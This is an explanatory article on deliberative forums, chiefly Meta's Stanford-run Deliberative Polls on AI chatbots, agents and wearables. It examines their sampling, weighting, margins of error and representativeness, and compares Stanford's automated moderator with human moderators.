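# Deliberative forums with nationally representative samples on AI chatbots and AI agents

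## What a deliberative forum is and how the method came to AI

A deliberative forum is an event in which a sample of the public learns about an issue, discusses it and then gives its views. Governments have used such forums for decades, on questions from electoral reform to city budgets. Since 2022 Meta has sponsored a series of them, called Community Forums, about its own products. The forums have been about AI since 2023. The first of these covered chatbots, and later ones covered AI wearables, such as smart glasses, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions for a user, such as booking or paying. Five other technology companies joined Meta for a forum on agents in 2025. All the AI forums use the Deliberative Poll, a method created in 1988 by James Fishkin, now director of Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The companies receive the results as advice and do not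 have to follow them.

### The Deliberative Poll

Fishkin started from a defect in ordinary opinion polling. Pollsters can get an answer to nearly any question, even one the respondent has never thought about. For example, most people have had little reason to form a view on whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations. Learning about the subject takes time, and one person's opinion has almost no effect on what a government or company does. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance", and Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, describes it as an incentive to stay uninformed. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, conventional polls therefore capture the public's "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

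In remarks quoted by democracy.community, Fishkin said that a deliberative forum gives people some reason to prepare, because each person has one voice in a small group instead of one in millions.

The organizers of a Deliberative Poll first survey a random, representative sample on an issue, then invite its members to spend a weekend deliberating on it, in person or, as with the company forums, online. Participants receive briefing materials (a document, often with videos) that explain the topic and give arguments for and against each proposal. A proposal is a policy statement that participants rate, usually from 0 to 10. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions for a plenary session, where the groups come together and experts who disagree with one another answer the questions. Afterward, participants take the original survey again. Some Deliberative Polls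 add a control group of people who answer both surveys but do not deliberate. Without a control group, it is hard to separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of taking a survey twice or reading the news in between.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 uses of the method in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. An early one, the National Issues Convention of 1996, had 466 participants. Some shifts in opinion have been very large. At a 2011 event in South Korea, the share of participants who thought unification with the North would benefit their country rose from 48 to 73 percent. In Sofia in 2007, the share who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighborhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent. The lab presents these shifts under the heading "Selected Results", so they are probably not typical. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meta Community Forum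 Results Analysis*, the report on the first forum about AI, that it is also a finding when an opinion doesn't change after people hear the counterarguments.

The lab interprets the changes in opinion found in the second survey as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. No election or later poll can check this claim directly, because it describes a hypothetical public. Its accuracy depends on how closely the participants resemble people who did not take part, and on how balanced the materials and experts are. The 2023 forum on chatbots, for instance, drew on an opt-in panel of people who had signed up with a polling firm to answer surveys, whereas the standard method calls for a random sample.

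The method aims to combine deliberation and political equality, which *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes as hard to achieve together. A referendum counts everyone equally but does not require anyone to study the question, while an expert committee studies it but leaves nearly everyone out. Against critics who doubted that a random group of citizens could do better, the paper argues that ordinary people can deliberate, that they benefit from it, and that the process neither biases nor polarizes them. Fishkin invented the method and Luskin has long advised his center, so both write as advocates for it.

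Compared with a normal survey, then, a Deliberative Poll adds information and discussion between two rounds of the same questions. A focus group also has discussion, but it is usually far too small to stand for a population. The citizens' assembly is a closer relative. For the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, compared 289 cases that public authorities had commissioned:

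| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people | 90 | 226 |
| Average length of meetings | 18.8 days, spread over 47 weeks | 1.6 days |
| Result | Detailed collective recommendations | Survey opinions and changes in opinion |

The last row matters most here. Members of an assembly develop recommendations together, vote on them and often attach a minority report. Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree, and they write no joint text. Each person rates the proposals alone, and the organizers report the averages. A company can learn from this how many people favor a given rule for chatbots after thinking about it. It learns much less about which rules those people would have written themselves, because the proposals were written before they arrived.

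### Meta's first two forums, 2022

Meta began with three online assemblies, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy consultancy it had hired, ran between February and April 2022 with Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* gives the total as 257 people. Watchdog groups were criticizing the company's handling of climate posts at the time, according to *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* in the newsletter Platformer. Brent Harris, Meta's vice president of governance, told Platformer that the company did not think it should be making so many of these decisions alone.

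The assemblies had to decide what Meta should do about climate posts that may mislead but contain no false claim for fact-checkers to debunk. Platformer gave the hypothetical example of a user with a large following who asks in midwinter why it is cold outside if climate change is real. After briefings from experts, participants voted on four options for Meta: inform users, for example with a warning or a label; reduce the spread of the posts; prohibit them; or do nothing.

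The Behavioural Insights Team reported that all three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought this would reduce discussion of the topic. The Americans disagreed sharply about which option was worst. Some rejected inaction and others rejected prohibition, but people across the political spectrum could accept labels and links.

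The consultancy noted that some participants had trouble telling misleading content from false content, a distinction central to the question, and that the organizers had not told participants how well each option was likely to work. The vote therefore shows that participants found labels the most acceptable option, but not that people who knew the evidence on labels would still have chosen them. A clear majority wanted Meta to use similar processes for other decisions, provided it acted on users' recommendations.

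In its write-up of the pilot, the Behavioural Insights Team listed deliberative polls among the formats still to explore. Meta ran one within the year, on a far larger scale than the pilot. In November 2022, *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (Harris, 2022) announced a forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual-reality spaces in which Meta was then investing. The forum took place that December, using Stanford's method and online platform.

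The hard part of the subject was "members-only" spaces. People join them by mutual consent and may want privacy there, which is a reason for the platform's owner to stay out. But harassment in an immersive setting may do severe harm, which is a reason to step in. Participants from 32 countries deliberated in 23 languages and rated 56 proposals on what Meta and other platform owners should do. A control group of similar size took the same surveys. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* puts the number of deliberators at "more than 6,300", while Meta lists a sample of 6,488.

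Support for intervention grew over the weekend, and it went to the milder measures:

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, creators must take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Where bullying is repeated, users get a notice on entering | 76% | 85% |
| Where bullying is repeated, creators may not make further members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
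| Where bullying is repeated, platforms remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Two cautions apply to these figures and to those from the forums on AI. First, how large a shift looks depends on the measure. Support for video capture rose by 12 percentage points, but its average rating rose only from 6.81 to 7.25 on the scale of 0 to 10. Second, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement gave participants' before and after figures without the control group's alongside them, so the table doesn't show how much of the change deliberation caused. Participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points.

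### The forums on AI

Meta published the metaverse results in June 2023. By then the release of ChatGPT had made chatbots a public issue. *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) reported that the company had committed to a similar process for generative AI. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, had contributed to this by arguing for "platform democracy", in which ordinary users help make a platform's policies.

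Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also commissioned deliberative projects, which *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) covers alongside Meta's. Meta seems to have been the only one of these companies to choose the Deliberative Poll. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the 2023 forum, "As far as I know, no company has done this before." Meta's public list includes all four forums on AI that had taken place by the end of 2025.

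| Date | Subject | Countries | Sample | Companies | Guiding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Meta | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Meta | How should agents offer proactive, personalized experiences, and how should they and users interact? |
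| November 2025 | AI agents (industry-wide forum) | India, United States | 503 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal | How should people use agents, and where do they see the most value in them? |
| November 2025 | AI wearables, such as smart glasses | India, United States | 550 | Meta | How do expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should decide the rules? |

Sources number these events differently. Stanford calls the 2023 forum the second Community Forum because it counts the metaverse forum as the first. Democracy Technologies calls it Meta's third, which matches Meta's own list, where the climate pilot also counts as a Community Forum.

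The industry-wide forum had different backers from the others. Stanford convened it, at first with Meta, the AI developer Cohere, the software company Oracle and the payments company PayPal. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026 with additional companies.

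For the 2022 metaverse forum, the organizers built one worldwide sample meant to represent social media users everywhere, with China as the main exception. For the forums on AI, they recruited a nationally representative sample in each country, which means the sample was recruited and weighted to match the country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample's make-up matches the population's.

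Participants also deliberate only with people from their own country. Chang and colleagues write that the 2023 event "should be seen as four independent deliberations", with separate recruitment and discussions in Portuguese, German, Spanish and English. The 2025 forum on wearables likewise consisted of two national Deliberative Polls, with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

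A multi-country forum is therefore a set of national forums, and its headline total combines their samples without representing any single population. An average across the four countries in 2023 would depend on the choice of countries, which Meta made, and all four have large numbers of Meta users. Agreement between countries is more informative because the groups reached it without hearing one another, although they worked from the same list of proposals.

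Meta has not always been consistent about what the results oblige a company to do. In a 2022 announcement, Harris wrote of "developing rules this way" but also described what participants would produce as "non-binding recommendations". The second description is the accurate one. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the chatbot forum as a complement to the input the company gets from experts, academics and others.

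When a government commissions a deliberation, it usually makes a formal agreement with the participants about follow-up, though often it promises only to consider their recommendations. Democracy Technologies found that there was no such agreement before the 2023 forum, and some participants seemed unsure why Meta was consulting them. For the metaverse forum, Harris promised only that Meta would publish the results with a response and explain any action it took. Meta has accepted tighter constraints from its Oversight Board, an outside panel founded in 2020. It has pledged to carry out the board's rulings on whether particular posts and accounts stay up, unless doing so would break the law.

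## Recruiting a sample that stands for a country

The organizers of the 2023 forum on chatbots hired YouGov, a polling firm, to recruit adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the four countries Meta had chosen. YouGov's opt-in panels have millions of members in many countries. Stanford's lab had worked with the firm since the late 2000s, including on the metaverse forum. The target was 200 participants per country, and nearly twice as many took part.

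### From 16,344 survey respondents to 1,545 participants

YouGov began with a baseline survey of 16,344 people. According to Chang and colleagues, it asked all of them whether they were interested in a series of online discussions and whether it could pass their email address to Stanford. A third said yes. YouGov invited 3,974 of these people to the forum and set aside the other 1,502 as a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in Stanford's forums, describes the assignment as random.

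The forum took place on the weekend of October 28 and 29. Afterward YouGov sent the second survey to everyone who had attended and to the whole control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the baseline survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
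| Took part and answered both surveys | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Participants as a share of those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who answered both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

These numbers come from the table in Chang and colleagues' report. The report's text has slightly different numbers for Spain and Germany, but only those in the table add up to the totals.

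Chang and colleagues report that 9.4 percent of the people surveyed took part. That slightly understates people's willingness, because the controls had said they were interested but were never invited. If YouGov had invited them and they had taken part at the same rate, the figure would have been about 13 percent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives typical acceptance rates of 8 to 13 percent for citizens' assemblies, which select their members by lottery.

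The forum's rate therefore looks fairly ordinary, but the two rates are calculated from different groups. An assembly's organizers usually count from invitations to the general public. YouGov's 16,344 respondents had already joined a panel and answered a survey, and many people would do neither. The forum's rate would be lower if it were calculated from the whole population, but nobody has published the numbers needed to work out how much lower.

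Most of the people who dropped out did so before the discussions began. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed Stanford's online platform, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it placed 1,602 people in at least one discussion room in 2023. That was only 57 more than the final number of participants. Roughly 2,370 of the people invited never reached a room. The developers suspect that attendance at online events is volatile partly because accepting the invitation commits people to so little. Someone who has agreed to travel to another city for a weekend has more reason to attend.

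Researchers know much less about who these 2,370 people were. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, by Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone, calls the question of who accepts such invitations "an open area of research". It uses the 2023 forum to compare the demographic traits of people who joined in different waves of recruitment, and how much they spoke, interrupted and voted. If late joiners differ from early ones, people who never join may differ even more. Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* examines the same forum, but mainly to learn how people want chatbots to behave. The best available evidence on who was missing is the make-up of the final sample, which points to people with little schooling.

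### Weighting

Before weighting, 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants, or 7.7 percent, had primary education or less. A later table in Chang and colleagues' report, which appears to use weighted figures, lists the same group at 21.7 percent. If so, weighting made these 26 people count almost three times as much.

YouGov calculated the weights by "raking". This method adjusts the sample to match the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until every trait fits. Suppose a country's adults are half women and half men, and 40 percent of them have a degree. A pollster has a sample of 100 with too many men and too many graduates:

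| | Women with a degree | Women without | Men with a degree | Men without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| After matching on gender | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| After matching on education | 24 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| After more rounds | 26.4 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 36.4 |
| Final weight per person | 0.88 | 2.36 | 0.45 | 1.21 |

The sample has 40 women and 60 men, so the pollster first multiplies each woman by 50/40 and each man by 50/60. This balances gender, but graduates make up 62.5 percent of the weighted sample instead of 40 percent. Multiplying graduates by 40/62.5 and everyone else by 60/37.5 corrects education but leaves women at 44 percent. After a few more rounds of adjustment, both traits fit, and a woman without a degree counts about five times as much as a man with one.

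In the 2023 forum, YouGov raked the sample on education and on age and gender combined. For the United States, it used a more elaborate procedure. It built a model population from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large official survey, and estimated how likely people with given traits were to belong to that population rather than the forum's sample. It used these estimates to set initial weights, then adjusted the weights for gender, age, race and education.

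Weighting can only correct for the traits it uses, and the education data were incomplete. In Germany, 65 percent of participants had the Abitur, the school certificate that qualifies pupils for university. Only a minority of German adults hold it. Chang and colleagues had no data on Germans' education after school, and when comparing participants with controls, they put 98 percent of Germans in a single category, "secondary education". They don't say whether the weights distinguished the Abitur from lower certificates. If the weights did not, the German results lean toward the views of the better educated even after weighting.

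The weighting also seems to have gone wrong in Brazil. YouGov weighted the participants and the controls separately, and the weighted share of controls with primary education or less was 13.2 percent. The participants' share would have been about the same if both groups had matched the same target. Chang and colleagues don't give the target for Brazil, so it is unclear which group's share is closer to it.

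### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance. Pollsters usually describe this with a 95 percent margin of error, the distance from the true figure within which 95 of 100 such samples would fall. For a share p in a sample of n people, the margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. It is then 4.9 percentage points either way for the 393 Americans and 6.2 points for a group of 250, about the size of a national sample in the later forums. Comparisons between countries have wider margins because both samples contribute error. A gap between the American and Brazilian participants needs to exceed about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Changes between the first and second surveys usually have narrower margins because the same people answer both times.

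Weighting widens the margin of error somewhat, because a few people's answers then have a large effect on the result. A common approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the size of an unweighted sample with the same precision. In the example above, the 100 people are equivalent to about 77. For Brazil, weighting by education alone reduces 336 participants to the equivalent of about 264, and the margin grows from 5.3 to 6.0 points. Weighting by age and gender would probably widen it a little more.

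This matters most for small subgroups. Chang and colleagues report that Americans with no more than primary education were about 20 points less supportive than others of making chatbots humanlike, but by their percentages, that group had 11 members. The margin of error for a random sample of 11 is about 30 points either way, so the finding shows almost nothing about Americans with little schooling.

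Strictly speaking, the margin-of-error formula does not apply to these forums, because it assumes that chance alone decided who was in the sample. People chose whether to join a panel, whether to express interest and whether to turn up, so the margins are best read as a minimum.

### Do the results generalize?

Chang and colleagues claim that because participants were "highly representative", the results "are generalizable to the general population of each country". Elsewhere they base the same conclusion on the weighting. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, which announced the results, described the participants as "scientific samples".

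Weighted results can stand for a country only if, among people of the same age, gender and education, those who took part hold roughly the same views as those who did not. For example, 60-year-old German women with the Abitur who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots must be fair stand-ins for those who would rather not.

Two studies give reasons to doubt this. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, ran a large field experiment on invitations to a citizens' assembly in Austria. Under the standard invitation, the people who joined were not representative in their "locus of control", the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them. YouGov did not weight on any trait like this, which could matter here because many of the proposals were about how much control users should have over a chatbot. Paulis and Pospieszna, in *Deliberative mini-publics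 as learning schools for democracy?*, describe a common bias toward politically engaged citizens, which they suspect affected their own results from a Polish assembly.

The subject may also discourage some people from taking part. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, Ballangé (2025) studied the panels that the European Union convened in 2021 and 2022 to discuss its future. Ballangé says that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow in transnational events like these, especially when the questions are complex. The Meta forums kept each country separate, which may help, but generative AI was a complex subject for most people in 2023.

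In the 2023 sample, between 59.5 and 64.2 percent of participants in each country had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum. That seems high for a general population only eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and people who already used chatbots may well have been keener to spend a weekend discussing them.

This could have changed the results in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. If only 30 percent of American adults had used a chatbot at the time, a 25-point gap between users and non-users would mean the sample overstated support for the proposal by about 7 points, more than the sampling error. In Brazil and Germany the two groups mostly agreed, so the same skew would have distorted the results less.

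Internet access is another problem, because people who are offline can't join an online panel and weighting can't add them. Older people with little schooling who are online have to stand for those who are not. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong point out that online events help some people, such as carers and those who find travel hard, but may exclude people with little technical skill, people with impairments that the software handles badly, and people with no quiet room at home.

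As general advice, the developers suggest that organizers could offer training and pay stipends, which participants could spend on a faster connection, childcare or even a rented space. But Chang and colleagues mention no such help in their account of the 2023 recruitment, so the suggestion doesn't answer the objection for that forum.

Besides the weighting, their main evidence for representativeness is a comparison of participants and controls before the deliberation. If the people who came had unusual opinions, their ratings of the proposals should have differed from those of the controls. In three countries, the ratings differed significantly on only a few proposals, with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. With about 36 proposals and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences per country.

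In Germany, however, participants and controls differed on 13 of 36 proposals, by up to 1.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Participants were more cautious about romantic relationships with chatbots (average rating 3.8 against 4.8) and about the use of people's online activity for personalization (4.0 against 5.0). They were also more in favor of relying on globally recognized authorities such as the World Health Organization. Chang and colleagues call the differences small and note that both groups were always on the same side of the issue. But if YouGov assigned people to the groups at random, as *Beyond Polarization* reports, the invited Germans and the German controls started out alike. The most likely explanation for the gap is then that the 40 percent of those invited who took part had different views from the 60 percent who didn't.

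The comparison is also limited in a more basic way in all four countries, because the controls had also said they were interested in taking part. Their similarity to the participants outside Germany shows that people who attended thought much like others who were willing to attend. It doesn't show what the 10,868 respondents who did not express interest, two-thirds of everyone surveyed, thought. YouGov had already interviewed these people once, so if the baseline survey included the proposals, comparing their ratings with the participants' would be a far better test. The organizers of a future forum could easily publish such a comparison.

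The results are a reasonable estimate of what online adults who are willing to discuss AI for a weekend would think, adjusted for age, gender and education. It is unknown how far their views differ from those of the rest of the country, so "generalizable" is too strong. Where 80 percent of participants favored a proposal, the sample would have to be implausibly biased for most of the public to oppose it, but where 55 percent did, most of the public could easily be opposed.

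A random sample would not depend on people who join panels, but those invited could still decline to take part, as most people invited to citizens' assemblies do.

### The samples of 2024 and 2025

The later forums had smaller national samples:

| Forum | Countries | People placed in a room | Participants | Average per country | Minimum margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | 4 | 1,602 | 1,545 | 386 | 5.0 points |
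| 2024, agents | 5 | 911 | 887 | 177 | 7.4 points |
| 2025, agents (industry-wide) | 2 | 535 | 503 | 252 | 6.2 points |
| 2025, wearables | 2 | 600 | 580 | 290 | 5.8 points |

The last column applies to a country of average size in each forum. The participant figure for wearables adds the 319 Americans and 261 Indians in Stanford's two results reports, while Meta lists 550.

The 2024 forum has the least precise national results. Chang and colleagues report that it had 1,033 controls, more than the number of participants. Few recruitment figures have been published. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 1,068 Indians answered the baseline survey, that the participant and control groups had 570 members combined, and that 271 people completed the survey after deliberating. Those 271 are about a quarter of the people surveyed at baseline, far above the 2023 rate, although the two baseline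 surveys may have screened people differently. If all 271 were participants, the other four countries had only about 154 participants each, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Stanford's reports on the 2025 forum on wearables describe the samples but include no recruitment funnel or description of the weighting. The American sample looks plausible. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 51 percent were women, 23 percent were 65 or older, 34 percent had at least a four-year degree and 24 percent lived in rural areas. Participants and controls were nearly identical in average age and education. Before the event, they differed significantly on only two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses.

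The Indian sample does not match India's population. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab calls it representative of the general population, but 62 percent of its members were men. (The report's appendix says 62 percent were women, presumably a labeling error.) About 45 percent were graduates, only 2 percent were 65 or older, and 63 percent lived in cities, though most Indians live in rural areas. The deliberations were in Hindi, which many Indians don't speak. Participants were also better educated than the controls. The sample probably represents young, urban, educated Hindi speakers better than it represents the country.

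The lab found no significant differences in ratings by gender, age or place of residence among the Indian participants. If these groups really agree, their unequal numbers matter less. But only about 46 of the 261 participants lived in rural areas and about six were 65 or older, too few to reveal any but very large differences. Place of residence did matter at first in the American half of the forum, where it could be tested on somewhat larger groups. Before deliberating, urban Americans gave glasses that constantly process their surroundings an average rating of 3.9, and rural Americans gave them 2.0.

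## Inside the forum: briefing, small groups, moderator and experts

In the 2025 forum on AI wearables, for example, participants compared an "always-on" proposal for AI glasses with two alternatives. The always-on glasses would process the wearer's surroundings all the time and choose what to record without involving the wearer. In one alternative, the glasses would choose what to record but ask permission first. In the other, the wearer would control both the processing and the recording.

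### Briefing materials

An advisory committee vets the briefing materials before the event. In 2023 the materials covered 38 proposals, according to Chang and colleagues. The materials for the forum on wearables also described what the devices can do, what people use them for and where the technology falls short.

The vetting matters because the arguments in the materials stay on participants' screens while the groups talk. An argument the committee overlooked can come up only if someone in the group or on the expert panel thinks of it.

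A Finnish forum is a useful comparison because its organizers named the people who checked the materials. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describe a Deliberative Poll held in November 2023 on four citizens' initiatives about drug policy and fuel taxes. A specialist from the Finnish parliament's information service helped write the briefing, and eight experts commented on the parts in their field. The experts included the chair of the Finnish Cannabis Association and a transport specialist from the car industry's information center. People with a stake in the outcome make good reviewers because they have a reason to object if the text favors the other side.

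For the forum on wearables, Stanford added a chatbot that participants could question before the event. It drew only on the briefing materials and did not answer unrelated questions. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 56.5 percent of the American participants and 85.2 percent of the Indian participants used it. The difference may be because the Indian participants also used AI tools more in daily life.

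The restriction keeps unvetted material from the internet out of the answers, though a language model can still misstate a text it is given. It also means the chatbot can't help someone who suspects that the briefing leaves something out. The usage figures don't show whether the chatbot helped people learn, because participants chose whether to use it and the keener ones may have learned more anyway.

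The American participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" (the most advanced AI systems) rose from 51 to 79 percent. The share who knew what a language model's "hallucinations" are (false statements presented as fact) rose from 38 to 55 percent. The share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12 to 13 percent. Participants therefore knew more of the vocabulary when they gave their final ratings, but the lab concludes that they did not necessarily understand better how AI works.

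### In the small groups

Participants join through a web browser. Stanford's platform assigns them to video rooms at random as they arrive, but latecomers can end up together because the software fills the rooms in order. Gelauff and colleagues designed the platform for groups of 8 to 15. Judging by their attendance figures, rooms averaged 10 or 11 people in each of the four forums on AI.

A session typically lasts about an hour. The software first explains the controls and invites people to introduce themselves, then takes them through three to six agenda items. A recorded voice introduces each item, sometimes after a short video, and the arguments for and against appear beside the video of the speakers. In some sessions participants spend the last 15 minutes writing questions for the experts.

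This leaves little time for each proposal. The developers list 3.8 hours of scheduled discussion in 2023, or six minutes for each of the 38 proposals. By their figures, the average person placed in a room spent only about two hours there, either because people missed sessions or because not every session was open to everyone. In the forum on wearables, the average was 1.7 hours. If ten people share two hours equally, each can speak for 12 minutes, and less once instructions and question-writing are taken out. But the proposals come in related sets, so an argument about privacy, for instance, may apply to several of them.

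Many participants who discussed always-on glasses objected that the glasses would record bystanders who did not want it. Many also worried about leaks and misuse of their own data. But participants also pointed out that constant processing could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings without repeatedly granting permission. Some liked the idea that the glasses could start recording on their own in an emergency.

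### The automated moderator

At an in-person Deliberative Poll, a trained moderator sits with each small group. In an account by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, Alice Siu says Stanford wanted an alternative because human moderators vary in quality and finding enough good ones gets harder as a forum grows. Even after many trainings, she says, some add their own views, which can deter participants from saying what they think. The Brown Institute's *Self-Moderating Online Focus Groups and Deliberation*, a 2020 description of the project, also mentions the risk that a few people dominate the conversation or that one topic uses up the time.

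The software on Stanford's platform, the automated moderator, takes over most of a human moderator's routine work:

| Task | How the automated moderator handles it |
|---|---|
| Taking turns | Participants click to join a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Anyone can break in for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem. |
| Encouraging quiet members | The software sends a private prompt to a person who has not spoken for about three minutes. After 20 seconds of silence, it prompts everyone. |
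| Keeping to the agenda | Any participant can call a vote on moving on. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, agree. If a group runs 20 percent over its time on an item, the software moves it on. |
| Responding to incivility | The software checks a live transcript for abusive language, and participants can report one another. The rest of the group then votes on whether the report is justified, and the software passes the result to a human supervisor. |
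| Choosing questions | Each participant can submit one question for the experts. The group ranks and edits the questions, then votes for two. |

People still supervise the event. They can watch any room without being seen, message participants, stop them from speaking or remove them.

Some prompts mention the argument from the briefing materials that the group has discussed least. If a group had talked about always-on glasses only as a threat to privacy, the software could prompt a quiet member with an argument in favor of the glasses.

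However, participants in the forum on wearables never saw these prompts. Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026 the platform logged the prompts as shown but failed to display them. Both November 2025 forums fall in this period, yet the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that the platform "nudged participants to speak" in the forum on wearables. The queue and the agenda were unaffected, but both forums lacked the main feature for drawing out quiet people and neglected arguments. Comparisons with the 2023 and 2024 forums should account for this.

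Even when it works properly, the automated moderator does not correct false statements. If someone says that the law already bans recording in public, another participant has to challenge the claim or the group has to ask the experts. This is deliberate. Stanford's guidelines also tell human moderators not to correct errors, add information or express opinions.

The software can measure how long someone has been silent, but it can't determine whether that person is confused, intimidated or happy to listen. Because it checks a transcript for abuse, it probably misses contempt expressed through tone or facial expression.

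The queue also gives everyone an equal chance to speak, but it doesn't ensure that everyone does. In early tests, the developers tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but its order was harder to follow, so they chose the simpler queue.

### Comparisons with human moderators

The developers first compared an April 2020 forum on solar power in Tokyo, where 157 people met on the platform, with an earlier in-person forum on a similar topic. Participants in the two forums were about equally satisfied. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because different people attended the two events, satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they deliberated, and the developers were evaluating their own product.

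The Finnish forum provides a much better test. Its organizers invited a random sample of 30,000 people, selected participants from the volunteers and assigned the 671 who took part at random to three settings. One group used Stanford's platform with the automated moderator, another met on Zoom with human moderators, and the third met face to face with the same human moderators. Everyone received the same kind of briefing and could question experts. Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, a presentation of preliminary results, gives average support for each initiative on a scale of 0 to 10, before and after the discussions:

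| | Automated moderator, online | Human moderator, online | Human moderator, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 237 | 234 | 200 |
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalize cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable by adjusting the tax | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
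| Factual questions answered correctly | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |

In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund conclude that the amount of opinion change differed slightly between the three settings, but that overall the setting did not affect the outcome. Each average moved in the same direction in all three settings, which supports this conclusion. Participants also learned a good deal in each setting.

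The sizes of the changes are less reassuring. Across the four initiatives, the average shift was about 0.8 points with the automated moderator, 1.0 with human moderators online and 1.5 face to face. The gap was widest on the fuel price initiative, where support fell by 0.4 points in the automated groups, 1.4 in the online groups with human moderators and 1.8 face to face. At the end, the automated groups still clearly favored that initiative, while the face-to-face groups were almost evenly balanced.

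The automated groups did not necessarily deliberate worse. A larger change isn't always a better one, and a human moderator might have caused some of it. The two online groups also used different software, so the moderator may not explain the whole difference. Jäske, who was still completing the statistical analysis, describes fuel taxation as technical and so hard to discuss. Human moderators may make more difference on technical subjects, which would matter for forums on AI, but a single experiment can't establish that.

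Jäske also found significant differences in how participants experienced the discussions. More than 90 percent were satisfied with the event overall, but those with the automated moderator were the least satisfied. They also gave the lowest ratings for being heard, daring to say what they really thought and having an important role in the discussion. They rated the automated moderator as the least even-handed, although it was built partly to avoid moderator bias. The human moderators often had to encourage quiet participants and restrain louder ones.

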